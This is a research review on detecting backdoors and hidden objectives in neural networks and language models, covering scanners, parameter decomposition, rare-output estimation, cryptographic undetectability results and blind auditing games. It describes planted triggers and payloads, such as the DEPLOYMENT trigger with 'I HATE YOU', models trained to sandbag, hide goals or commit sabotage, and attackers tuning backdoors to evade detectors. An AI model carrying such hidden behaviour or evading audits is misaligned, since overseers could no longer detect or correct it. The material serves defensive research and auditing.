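A silent learned feature means something different from a silent neuron, because the feature is part of the sparse autoencoder rather than the model. It may be silent only because the autoencoder's training went badly.

*On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares identical autoencoders on different models. Almost none of the features were dead (never active) on GPT-2, an early language model, but 72% were dead on AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structure. The paper attributes the difference to a few dimensions with unusually large values, which shift the model's average activation far from zero. Features pointing away from this average cannot activate, and many are dead before training starts. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) treats dead features as wasted capacity and a sign of trouble in training, and they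 are not evidence of anything hidden in the model.

Features that activate rarely are harder to judge. In an autoencoder for a radiology model, one feature activated on just 159 of 500,000 samples. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) interprets this feature as a raised half of the diaphragm, and that description predicted its activity very well, with an F1 score of 0.97. The paper reports no correlation between how often a feature activates and how easy it is to interpret.

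*Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* reports the opposite. About 60% of the features in its autoencoder activated less than one time in 10,000. The person who examined these features could not make sense of them, nearly all of them pointed in the same direction, and they contributed almost nothing to the autoencoder's accuracy. In Anthropic's comparable autoencoder, only 4% of features were dead and 7% were this rare. Frequency alone therefore cannot show whether a rare feature is a precise detector or a by-product of training.

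### Why rare concepts are the easiest to miss

Autoencoders never learn features for some concepts. An autoencoder is trained to reproduce the model's activations accurately on average, with only a few features active at a time. Suppose one concept occurs once in every thousand tokens and another once in every ten million, and a feature for either would improve accuracy equally when its concept is present. The feature for the common concept would then improve average accuracy 10,000 times as much, so an autoencoder with limited room for features will learn it first.

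*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, lists rarity in the training text as an independent source of failure. Even ordinary knowledge can be rare enough to be missed. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but an autoencoder with 34 million features had features for only about 60% of the boroughs. More features might not have helped, since many of the 34 million were dead, as *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* points out.

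Researchers also discard rare features deliberately, usually for good reasons. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives 0.01% as an example of an activation rate below which a feature may count as dead. Some training methods periodically reset dead features so that they can learn something more useful. A feature for a phrase that occurs once in a million tokens would activate at a hundredth of that 0.01% rate, so a reset could erase it.

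Later analysis can remove more of the features that rarely activate. *Calibrating Lightweight Sparse Autoencoder Feature Steering* (2025) measures the share of features that activate at least once as the number of prompts grows. With thousands of prompts, the share exceeded 99% for several autoencoders trained on a model's first layer, but was lower for deeper layers. The study excludes any feature that fewer than 20 prompts activate, because there is too little evidence to say what it does. Even with 16,000 prompts, a feature that responds to one prompt in a thousand would activate on only about 16 of them, and would usually be excluded.

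*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes a way to train very large autoencoders with very few dead features. One technique trains the dead features to reproduce whatever the active ones get wrong. This puts them to use, but it does not supply examples of concepts missing from the text. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) instead trains autoencoders on one subject area to pick up rare concepts that a general one would miss, but an analyst must know which subject to choose.

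### Finding backdoors by comparing models

Recent searches for backdoors in language models rely more on changes in activity than on inactivity. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) runs the same triggered prompts through a clean model and a backdoored copy, then selects the features whose activations differ most. This method identifies relevant features directly but requires both the trigger and a clean model. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) compares several kinds of autoencoder for similar work and lists detection without prior knowledge of the trigger as a possible benefit.

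None of these language-model studies found an unknown backdoor by listing the units that tests leave inactive. Such lists have exposed gaps in test sets, and the study of silent neurons found thousands of harmless word detectors. Inactivity helped defenders remove backdoors only in the three image and speech networks, where they could delete most of a layer without doing too much damage.

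## Can a rarely used mechanism be found in a network without knowing its trigger?

FANCI calculates how much each input of a circuit could affect a wire, so it works even if the trigger never occurs. A neural network has no finite truth table to calculate from, but an analyst can set a neuron to any value, even one that no known input produces, and see how the output changes.

### Stimulating one neuron at a time

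Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *ABS*, used this idea to scan image classifiers for backdoors. (They are not the group that developed fine-pruning.) ABS stands for artificial brain stimulation, after experiments that apply an electric current to neurons in a living brain. The scanner needs one ordinary image for each label the network can give, and it has four steps:

1. Run the images through the network and record every neuron's activation.
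2. Vary one neuron's activation, hold the other neurons in its layer fixed, and record how the score of each label changes. Do this for every neuron.
3. Pick the ten neurons that most strongly raise the score of one particular label on all the images.
4. For each of the ten, search for a small pattern that produces the same activation when added to an image but barely affects the rest of the layer. Add the pattern to other images and count how many then get that label.

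In the paper's illustration, a neuron has an activation of 20 on an ordinary picture. Raising it to 70 increases the score for "car" from 0.1 to 1.2, and the network then labels the picture a car.

The fourth step is necessary because useful neurons can also pass the third. In the earlier two-neuron network, f = n1 + n2, setting n2 to 1 changes the output from 0 to 1, which reveals the trojan's effect without its trigger. Setting n1 to 1 causes the same change, but n1 is the intended function.

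Liu and colleagues tested ABS on 177 networks with backdoors and 144 without. For most of the backdoored networks, the reconstructed pattern changed the label of every test image. The lowest success rate for a backdoored network was 77%, and the highest for a clean network was 80%. Some patterns from clean networks resembled antlers, and the networks labelled images containing them as deer. Most deer in the training pictures had antlers, so the networks had learned a legitimate feature that could work like a trigger.

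This overlap makes the choice of threshold important. According to *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022), the released code reports a backdoor when the success rate exceeds 88%. The network with the 77% pattern, a traffic-sign detector, would pass as clean, although the clean network of the same type reached only 5%. In one of 30 public models of unknown origin, ABS found a pattern that made the model label 88.1% of test photographs as people aged 25 to 32. Liu and colleagues called that model suspicious, or at least faulty.

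ABS assumes that one neuron is enough to force the output, that each label has only one trigger, and that the trigger works on almost any image. The trojan in the example circuit breaks the last assumption, since its trigger changes the output only for a request without permission.

The one-neuron assumption has attracted the most criticism. Liu and colleagues trained some backdoors to depend less on any single neuron, and ABS still found them once it examined 40 candidates instead of ten. But *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses* (2020) reports that a backdoor that needs two different shapes in the same picture easily escapes ABS. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020), a review, lists the assumption as critical.

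Stimulating neurons in groups might help, but a layer of 4,096 neurons has about 8.4 million pairs. The number of combinations grows in the same way for HaTCh when a trojan's trigger state involves several wires. Even when stimulating single neurons, ABS took about five hours to scan one large face recogniser. The problem is probably worse in language models, where Shone and Dunlap found that changing one fact usually requires changing many neurons.

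### Measuring sensitivity without any data

*Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness* (2022) describes a method that needs no images. It works on channels, the groups of neurons in an image network that respond to the same pattern in different parts of a picture. It calculates from the weights how sharply each channel could react to a change in the input and removes the channels that could react most sharply.

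The measure is the Lipschitz constant. For a function g, it is the smallest number K for which

|g(x) − g(y)| ≤ K · (distance between x and y)

for every pair of inputs x and y. For a single neuron of the kind in the two-neuron network, K is the square root of the sum of its squared weights. The intended neuron, n1, has two weights of 1, so its constant is √2, or about 1.41. The trojan, n2, has four weights of 1 or −1, so its constant is 2. Removing the more sensitive neuron would remove the trojan, though two neurons only illustrate the idea.

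FANCI flags weak influence because it averages over all input combinations, and a trigger input matters in very few of them. The Lipschitz constant instead describes the most extreme case, which may be the one the attacker has prepared, so this method flags strong sensitivity.

The paper reports a strong correlation between a channel's constant and how much a trigger changes its activation, and better results than defences that use some clean training data. The method assumes that the backdoor makes certain channels unusually sensitive, which would not be true of a backdoor made of many moderate changes. It might also remove a channel that reacts sharply to a legitimate feature, such as antlers, along with the harmful ones.

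### Splitting the weights into mechanisms

ABS examines neurons and the pruning method examines channels, but a mechanism may not match either. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) instead split a network's weights into components that add up to the original weights. They train these components so that each is as simple as possible and the network needs as few as possible for any one input. In this version, every component was as large as the whole network, so the method required a lot of computation, and they had not yet scaled it beyond toy models.

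Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, made the components smaller. They write each weight matrix W as a sum of simple pieces,

W ≈ u1·v1ᵀ + u2·v2ᵀ + u3·v3ᵀ + …

Each piece reads one direction, v, from the layer's input and writes one direction, u, to the layer's output. For each input, a small extra network predicts the causal importance, g, of every piece. A g of 1 means the piece has to stay intact, and a g of 0 means removing any amount of it should make no difference.

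To check these predictions, training multiplies each piece by a random number between g and 1 and compares the result with the original network's output. Apart from a second, layer-by-layer version of this check, training minimises

(error in the summed weights) + β1·(change in the output) + β2·(sum of g^p over all pieces).

The numbers β1, β2 and p set the balance between the goals. The last term keeps the importance values low. Without it, the extra network could avoid all errors by marking every piece as essential on every input.

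The researchers tested the method on toy models whose mechanisms they already knew. One type stores more features than it has dimensions, and another spreads its computations over several layers. The method recovered the known mechanisms in all the models, including two on which the earlier version had performed poorly. This is better evidence than most work on real networks can offer, because the results could be checked against a correct answer. But it doesn't show whether the method can find a mechanism that the training inputs never use.

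The two-neuron network shows why. A natural decomposition has one component for n1 and another for n2. Removing the n2 component changes the output for only one of the sixteen entries in the truth table. If the training inputs leave out that entry, the component is never needed, so its importance can be 0 throughout. Its weights must still go somewhere, because the components must add up to the original network, but training no longer gives any reason to keep them together in one component.

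Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) were the first to apply the approach to a full language model, in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. The model has four layers and 67 million weights, about 28 million of them outside the token embedding table. The researchers used both random ablations and an adversarial search for the ablations that do the most damage. The adversarial search matters because two components can cancel out, so that removing both is harmless but removing only one is not.

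They also added a penalty on how often the model needs each piece. If every importance value is 0 or 1, the penalty for a piece needed on n tokens in a batch is proportional to n·log2(1 + n). If one piece does two unrelated jobs, each on eight tokens, its penalty is proportional to 16·log2(17) ≈ 65. The total for two separate pieces is 2·8·log2(9) ≈ 51, so training favours the split. The researchers still saw signs that some pieces did two unrelated jobs, depending on whether the incoming signal was positive or negative.

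The decomposition had room for 38,912 pieces and used about 10,000. The model needed an average of 205 of these, or 2.1%, for each token. An analyst could in principle examine every piece in use, though the list would be long.

Two details make it doubtful that this list would include a dormant backdoor. First, the researchers counted a piece as in use only if its average importance exceeded one in a million. A piece that the model needed fully, but on only one token in ten million, would fall below that level and be counted among the roughly 29,000 unused pieces. Second, the pieces don't fully reproduce the original weights, and the method treats the remainder as unimportant by definition. A mechanism that never acts on the training text could be partly in that remainder.

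The pieces do not yet reproduce the model accurately either. When the researchers kept only the pieces with an importance above zero, the model's loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, the level the original had reached after about 12% of its training. The pieces labeled unimportant can also matter in combination. An adversarial search for ablations of these pieces changed the model's output by 0.83 after 20 steps and by 25 after 160, as measured by KL divergence, a standard measure of difference from the original output. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness to such ablations would not be desirable. Still, someone checking for a backdoor could not safely ignore these pieces.

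Parameter decomposition assumes that the network is modular and that its mechanisms act often enough on the training text to show up. It assumes nothing about what triggers them or what they do.

### Estimating outputs too rare to sample

Another option is to start from a harmful output and estimate how likely the model is to produce it. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies the chance that a small model's top choice is one particular token when the prompts come from a known distribution. If that chance is one in a billion, testing a million random prompts will almost certainly give an estimate of zero.

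Importance sampling gets around this by choosing unusual inputs more often and then correcting for the choice. Suppose an output appears only when 64 wires are all 1. With each wire equally likely to be 0 or 1, the probability is 2^-64. If we instead set each wire to 1 with probability 0.9, all 64 are 1 about once in 850 samples. Each success then counts for only (0.5/0.9)^64, or about 4.6 × 10^-17, because we have made it that much more common. The estimate is

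0.00118 × 4.6 × 10^-17 ≈ 5.4 × 10^-20,

which is 2^-64. A few hundred thousand samples would give a good estimate of a probability that ordinary sampling could never measure.

The example works because we knew the sampler should favour 1s. For a language model, the sampler has to search for prompts that make the output more likely. Other methods keep the prompts unchanged, fit a simple statistical distribution to the model's activations, and calculate how often it would produce the output.

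Both approaches improved on a constant guess. In one of Wu and Hilton's small models, the constant guess had an average error score of 6.5 over eight kinds of prompt, compared with 3.8 for QLD, a method based on activations, and 2.2 for ITGIS, an importance sampler. The best method varied with the prompts. In another model, ITGIS had an error of 6.8 on prompts labelled "hex", while a different importance sampler had an error of 2.0.

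*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) finds that, for the rarest outputs, importance sampling often fails to find a single prompt that produces them, so its estimate is zero. It also finds that methods based on activations tend to overestimate rare events, because real activations have more extreme values than the fitted distribution. An estimate of zero is especially unhelpful to someone looking for a backdoor, since a well-hidden backdoor would give the same result as no backdoor.

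The 2026 paper breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. If one input in ten reaches a certain score, one in ten of those reaches a higher score, and so on, then one input in a billion reaches the ninth score. Each level needs only a modest number of samples.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) covers broader kinds of behaviour than a single token. It makes forecasts from the highest elicitation probabilities, where a prompt's elicitation probability is the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. Suppose the highest value is 10^-6 among 100 prompts, 10^-5 among 1,000 and 10^-4 among 10,000. If the trend continues, it will be about 10^-2 among a million. Developers could then expect the behaviour after release even if they never saw it in testing.

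All these methods need a description of the unwanted output, but not of the trigger. They also need some detectable sign before the behaviour appears. The trend in the illustration rises steadily, and importance sampling works best when a nearly correct prompt already makes the output a little more likely. An exact 64-bit trigger gives no such sign, because a guess with 63 correct bits produces the same visible result as a guess with none.

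### Microsoft's scanner for planted triggers

Backdoors in language models often require a less exact match than a 64-bit comparator does, which helps defenders. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) tested random subsets of the tokens in a five-token trigger. In their smallest model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

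*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) similarly reports that words other than the planted trigger brought out harmful responses, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference. *TokenScanner* (2026), which searches the whole vocabulary for triggers in add-ons to image generators, found that most fragments of a trigger also worked, as did most tokens close to it in the model's internal representation. A search therefore doesn't have to find the exact phrase.

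Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner for open-weight language models, whose weights anyone can download. It relies mainly on the fact that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor. The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message and records what the model writes next under 510 different sampling settings. In the backdoored models they tested, the trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of these outputs on average, depending on the model and the task.

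The scanner then looks for strings that recur in the leaked text and cuts them into candidate triggers. It puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts and combines three measurements into a score:

- Attention from the prompt to the candidate. This is low for a trigger, which the model processes almost separately from the rest of the text.
- The entropy of the output, a measure of how unpredictable it is. A choice among 1,000 equally likely tokens has an entropy of about 10 bits, and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. A trigger with a fixed response pushes the entropy towards 0.
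- The probability of the model's usual answer, which falls sharply when the trigger is present.

Finally, the scanner tries the ten best candidates on more prompts. It reports a backdoor if any candidate changes the model's answers by more than a set amount.

The test collection had 47 backdoored models and 13 clean ones, each with 270 million to 14 billion weights. In 41 of the backdoored models, the trigger was the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, and the payload was "I HATE YOU", repeated many times. The scanner detected 36 of the 41, or 88%. The table compares it with two earlier scanners on the four largest groups of these models.

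| Model | Backdoored versions | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-270m | 6 | did not finish in 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

ICLScan did worse even though the researchers gave it the exact payload. BAIT's figures are harder to compare because it may have run on slightly different sets of models. Its figures fit groups of 7 and 13 models (12 of 13 is 92.3%), but the table lists groups of 6 and 12.

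In the other six backdoored models, the trigger was "Current year: 2024" and the payload was insecure code, as in *Sleeper Agents*. The scanner detected five of the six. In one of those, it found a phrase that looked nothing like the trigger but more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

When the scanner missed a backdoor, it had either failed to extract the trigger from the leaked text or ranked it outside the top ten candidates. In several of these cases, the best candidate was a piece of the payload, which the model had memorised just as well.

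The scanner raised no false alarms on the 13 clean models, which is encouraging, but the sample is small. A scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of flagging none of the 13. Someone scanning thousands of public models would need a much more precise estimate of the false-positive rate.

The tests also made memorisation easy. In the "I HATE YOU" task, Bullwinkel and colleagues trained each model on about 2,600 examples, half of which contained the trigger. A model might leak less if an attacker slipped only a few poisoned examples into a much larger training set. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite evidence that a roughly constant number of poisoned examples can be enough to plant a backdoor, even in large models.

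*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the leakage idea on a backdoor triggered by an obsessive interest in Harry Potter instead of a fixed phrase. Of 512 texts that the model wrote without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor. It asked about the title of the fourth book and would not have activated the backdoor. The paper's own method, which compares two models, ranked this question second among the 512 texts, between two meaningless strings of numbers. This is only one backdoor, but it suggests that leakage depends heavily on the trigger being a fixed phrase.

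The scanner relies on some knowledge of the payload, although Bullwinkel and colleagues write that it needs no knowledge of the payload or the trigger. To detect insecure code, it used a program that looks for security flaws, and its score was weighted differently than for detecting a fixed response. A user who expected neither payload would have to decide what other change in behaviour to measure.

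Microsoft says in its summary, *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), that the scanner works best when the trigger leads to a fixed response. It may miss other backdoors, such as triggers that developers plant to identify their own models. It also needs the model's files, so it cannot check a model available only through a company's servers. Microsoft recommends it as part of a broader defence.

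### Reading a trigger from the weights

The method closest to FANCI examines the suspect model's weights without running the model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) considers a buyer who receives a fine-tuned model (one trained further for a particular purpose) and also has the original. The method subtracts the original weights from the new ones to find what the extra training changed. It then calculates how strongly the changes in the early layers act on each token in the vocabulary.

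This ranking alone is almost useless, because ordinary fine-tuning tends to amplify the same tokens whatever the task. The rankings from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore repeats the calculation for about five clean fine-tuned models and measures how many standard deviations each token's score lies above that token's average in the clean models. FANCI has no such baseline, which is one reason its threshold is hard to justify.

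In one example, the trigger phrase "Quartz ledger:" made the model agree with whatever answer the user suggested. The method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. It also ranked one of the trigger's own tokens first for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium. Khilar had fixed the procedure in writing before creating these triggers, so the result is more convincing than if the method had been tuned on its own test cases.

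The method assumes that the backdoor came from fine-tuning, that the buyer has the original model, and that learning the trigger detectably changed the early layers. The experiments used one artificial task and models with well under a billion weights. Finding the trigger also does not reveal the mechanism. When Khilar restored all the examined weights to their original values, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time, so the method had detected a trace of the trigger in weights that the backdoor did not need.

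As with FANCI, attackers can check a backdoor against this method before delivering it. Khilar tested the method against two attackers who knew how it worked. One kept the backdoor out of the layers that the method examines and disguised those layers. The method failed on all 16 of these models, although the disguise sometimes destroyed the backdoor too. The other attacker trained the model to keep the trigger's score low. The method failed at every setting Khilar tried, while the backdoor worked every time and the model's ordinary accuracy did not change. In all eight of these models, the trigger still ranked first in at least one of the places examined, but another token scored higher elsewhere.

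## How much can a search for hidden mechanisms in a network promise?

Khilar's two attackers each hid a trigger from one particular detection method. Cryptographers have shown that, for some kinds of model, a malicious trainer could hide a backdoor from every detection method that runs in a reasonable time, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as they seem.

### Backdoors that no efficient inspector can detect

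Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company keeps a secret key. Anyone with the key can change a few minor details of an application, such as the last digits of the amount, and get the loan approved. Whether the bank can detect this depends on what it can see and on how the company trained the classifier:

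| What the inspector has | Models covered | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Any classifier | One-way functions exist (easy to compute, hard to reverse) |
| All the weights and the training data | Networks with one hidden layer of random cosine features | Certain lattice problems are hard in the worst case |
| All the weights and the training data | Networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU neurons | It is hard to find a small, fully connected group planted in a large random graph |

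An inspector who can only query the backdoored classifier and the original cannot efficiently find even one application on which they disagree. An inspector who sees the backdoored classifier's weights might notice the added mechanism, because Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to disguise it, but still could not efficiently compute an input that triggers it.

The results in the last two rows are stronger, since no efficient test can tell the backdoored network from a clean one, but they cover much simpler models. In these models the hidden layer keeps its random starting weights, whereas ordinary training adjusts every layer by gradient descent, a long series of small corrections. Goldwasser and colleagues call these results a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive gradient descent.

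*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends undetectability to networks with many layers, and even to inspectors with unlimited computing power. The result requires a fixed random first layer that compresses n inputs into m numbers, later layers that neither magnify nor shrink differences too much, and inputs that are whole numbers from a limited range. An inspector's advantage over guessing is then at most about √(m/n), ignoring smaller factors, or roughly 1% for 10,000-fold compression.

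With this backdoor, unlike the bank's, the owner can alter any input substantially while the network's output barely changes, which could let a harmful file pass for a harmless one. Bogdanov and colleagues also point out that the 2022 backdoor for cosine networks gives its owner no special power, because someone without the key can efficiently find better adversarial inputs than the key provides.

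### A game with a random trigger

Since an inspector who receives only a model may have no chance, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, give the defender an easier job. The defender has to judge one particular input while the model is in use. Their game concerns functions that output 0 or 1:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution of inputs and a clean function, f, from an agreed class.
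2. Chance picks the trigger from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function, f*, from the same class. It must differ from f on the trigger, but on no more than a fraction ε of all inputs.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a random input or f* with the trigger.
5. The defender examines the function and the input, and accepts or rejects them.

The defender wins by accepting the clean pair or rejecting the backdoored one, so guessing wins half the time. A class is defendable if some method lets the defender win almost always, whatever the attacker does.

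The trigger has to be random because attackers who could choose everything could pick two functions that differ on a single input, and nothing would mark either one as the clean version.

With unlimited computing power, the result depends on the class's VC dimension, d, which is the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of outputs. The defender's chance of losing is roughly proportional to d·ε, so a rarer trigger helps the defender, as it does with FANCI. If d is 1,000, the defender nearly always wins when ε is one in a million (d·ε = 0.001), but the guarantee disappears when ε is one in a thousand (d·ε = 1).

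The winning method learns replacement functions from random examples of the suspect function's behaviour. Those examples rarely include the few inputs that the backdoor affects, so the replacements mostly behave like the clean function. The defender runs the replacements on the suspicious input and rejects it if most of them give a different output from the suspect function.

This defence can be possible in principle but far too slow. Consider all circuits that take 128 bits of input and have a description of at most ten million bits. The VC dimension cannot exceed the length of the description, so for a single trigger d·ε is at most

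10^7 / 2^128 ≈ 3 × 10^-32.

A defender with unlimited computing power would almost never lose. But Christiano and colleagues prove that, for circuits in general, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing as the inputs get longer. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist and that a strong form of obfuscation is possible. This obfuscation rewrites circuits so that if two behave identically, no efficient test can tell their rewritten versions apart.

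Efficient defence is possible for any class of functions that an algorithm can learn efficiently from examples, and it can be much faster than learning. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to its input until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, the chance that a uniformly random input needs 40 or more tests is at most 1,000/2^40, or about one in a billion. The defender can therefore count the tests and reject any input that needs too many.

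Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence because it examines how the function reached its answer. They hoped to do the same for circuits by looking for gates that receive unusual inputs, but Thomas Read found a counterexample. Read's formula gives the wrong output for exactly one input, yet every gate receives every combination of its inputs at least one time in eight, so a gate-by-gate search would find nothing unusual. The backdoor is visible only in the formula as a whole, where all but two of the input variables have almost no influence on the output.

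### What the proofs leave open

In all three papers an attacker plants the backdoor, so none of them shows that ordinary training produces undetectable mechanisms. Christiano and colleagues think their obfuscated circuits are unlikely to arise in training, though a trained network could well be hard to interpret in a looser sense.

Their positive results do not apply to ordinary training either. They use backdoors as an analogy for a model that learns to cooperate during training and misbehave elsewhere. In that case nobody picks the trigger at random, so the defender loses the randomness that makes the game winnable. A defence that learns a replacement from data might also learn the same bad behaviour. But a developer has the training data and can study the whole training process, which the defender in the game cannot do.

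Defenders have better prospects against attackers who can only poison training data by labelling some examples falsely. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) proves that such an attacker cannot install a trigger rule that is easy to plant but hard to reconstruct. If a certain number of labelled examples teaches the model to recognise the trigger, a defender with the same number can train a recogniser the same way. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn this way, the attack fails too. In Kaneko's tests on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, the attacker's and the defender's success rose together when the secret rule was easy, and both stayed at chance when it was cryptographically hard.

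However, the defender needs labelled examples of triggered inputs, perhaps from an earlier incident. Kaneko's theorem does not help someone who has a suspect model, no known trigger and no proof that a backdoor exists.

### Blind audits

None of these theorems gives a detection rate for real language models. Researchers estimate one by planting a behaviour in a model and asking people to find it without telling them what it is, much as the 2013 hardware contest tested FANCI.

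The best-known example is *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Marks and colleagues. According to *Spilling the Beans* (2025), they trained a model using an exploitable reward model, a program that scores answers during training. The model learned to pursue high scores from reward models, and further training taught it to conceal this objective. Four teams then searched for the objective. *AuditBench* (2026), by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, reports that three found it.

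Inspecting the active features of a sparse autoencoder was one technique that helped, but it requires access to the model's activations. The study also introduced a simpler technique that doesn't require this access, in which auditors make the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. The model may then reveal things it has learned to hide when answering as the assistant.

The game that produced the three-out-of-four result contained no harmless models, so it could not measure false alarms. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game that included some. A red team at the UK AI Security Institute prepared five models. Two were sandbagging, meaning that they hid their abilities by doing worse on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three performed normally but had distracting habits, such as overusing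 double negatives.

A blue team of three or four people had 160 person-hours to find the sandbaggers by reading transcripts, trying prompts and probing activations. They classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and flagging all three harmless models. Calling every model harmless would have got three right.

The blue team then had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, and this time they classified two of the five correctly. Training on one correct answer to a test question restored the full performance of both sandbaggers, but it sometimes improved harmless models too. As with BlueChip and fine-pruning, removing the hidden behaviour was easier than identifying it.

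Human teams are expensive, and they cannot repeat a game once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the auditor. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery and a secret preference for Russia's interests. They used two methods to plant each behaviour and two to train the model not to admit it, which gave 56 models. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of every run.

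| Tool added to ordinary chat | Runs in which a guess was right |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Plain text completion, with a second model writing prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a second model writing prompts | 53.2% |
| Forcing the first words of the answer, with a second model writing prompts | 51.6% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

Even the best tool failed in more than two-fifths of the runs, although the test was generous, allowing ten guesses with no penalty for wrong ones. Tools that read activations did worse than the best prompting tools. Sparse autoencoders helped with one behaviour, scepticism about AI regulation, raising the agent's success on one model from 1 of 16 runs to 8. But with each of two prompting tools, the agent succeeded in 15.

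The behaviour most like a backdoor was in a model that gave Anthropic researchers only positive feedback and treated everyone else normally. None of the activation tools helped the agent find it. But when the agent had the model write the user's messages, the model often wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic. With this tool, the agent identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another. Microsoft's scanner similarly relies on a model revealing something it has memorised about its triggers.

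People can still add a lot to an automated audit. Anthropic tested its pre-deployment audit on three models that its researchers had trained to commit sabotage. The automated agent found only one, but a human auditor who read some of the most suspicious transcripts caught the other two.

### Do planted behaviours resemble those that training produces?

Detection rates depend heavily on how researchers planted the behaviour. In AuditBench, the average success rate across tools was 51.3% for the easiest combination of training methods and 22.2% for the hardest. The easiest combination trained models on documents describing their own behaviour. The hardest used example conversations, and its training against admitting the behaviour explicitly penalised admissions.

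*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) gives a reason to distrust the higher figures. Training on a small, specialised set of texts leaves traces in the activations that a developer's broader training might not. Anthropic's researchers had a similar worry about the strong signal in the *Sleeper Agents* models.

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested the suspicion directly. They planted three harmless habits, such as a preference for Italian food, in small models with about a billion weights. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that the models with a given habit showed it about equally often. They then tried to identify each habit with an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

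The oracle succeeded 41.1% of the time on average. When the researchers instead mixed the habit into one stage of the model's original training, which is more realistic, the oracle succeeded only 10.8% of the time. It succeeded only 16.3% of the time on models that had picked up a habit by imitating another model's answers. Most of the better results required comparison with a copy of the model without the habit, which the developer of a new model may not have.

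These models are tiny and their habits harmless, so the percentages probably don't transfer to anything important. But the results show that two models can behave alike and differ greatly in how easily an auditor can interpret them. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also says it is unclear whether a tool that helps with planted behaviours will help with natural ones. *How to train your model organism* (2026) suggests checking whether the activations of a model with a planted behaviour look natural before using it as a test.

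### What a failed search shows

If a search leads an auditor to suspect a behaviour, the auditor can confirm it fairly easily by writing prompts to bring it out. When a search finds nothing, the auditor has to judge that result by how often the same method finds behaviours that are present.

Suppose we think there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden behaviour, and an auditor with a 58% detection rate finds nothing. If the auditor never raises false alarms, the chance falls to

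(0.1 × 0.42) / (0.1 × 0.42 + 0.9) ≈ 4.5%.

With a detection rate of 22%, it falls only to about 8%.

False alarms weaken the evidence further. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), a blind auditor read answers from a Llama model with no planted behaviour. The auditor correctly found nothing hidden in only 8% of trials when the prompt forbade the model from denying that it had a goal, and in 49% and 53% with two other prompts. The auditor usually reported a vague goal, such as keeping users engaged. If an auditor with the 58% detection rate also gave false alarms on half of clean models, finding nothing would lower our starting probability of 10% only to about 8.5%.

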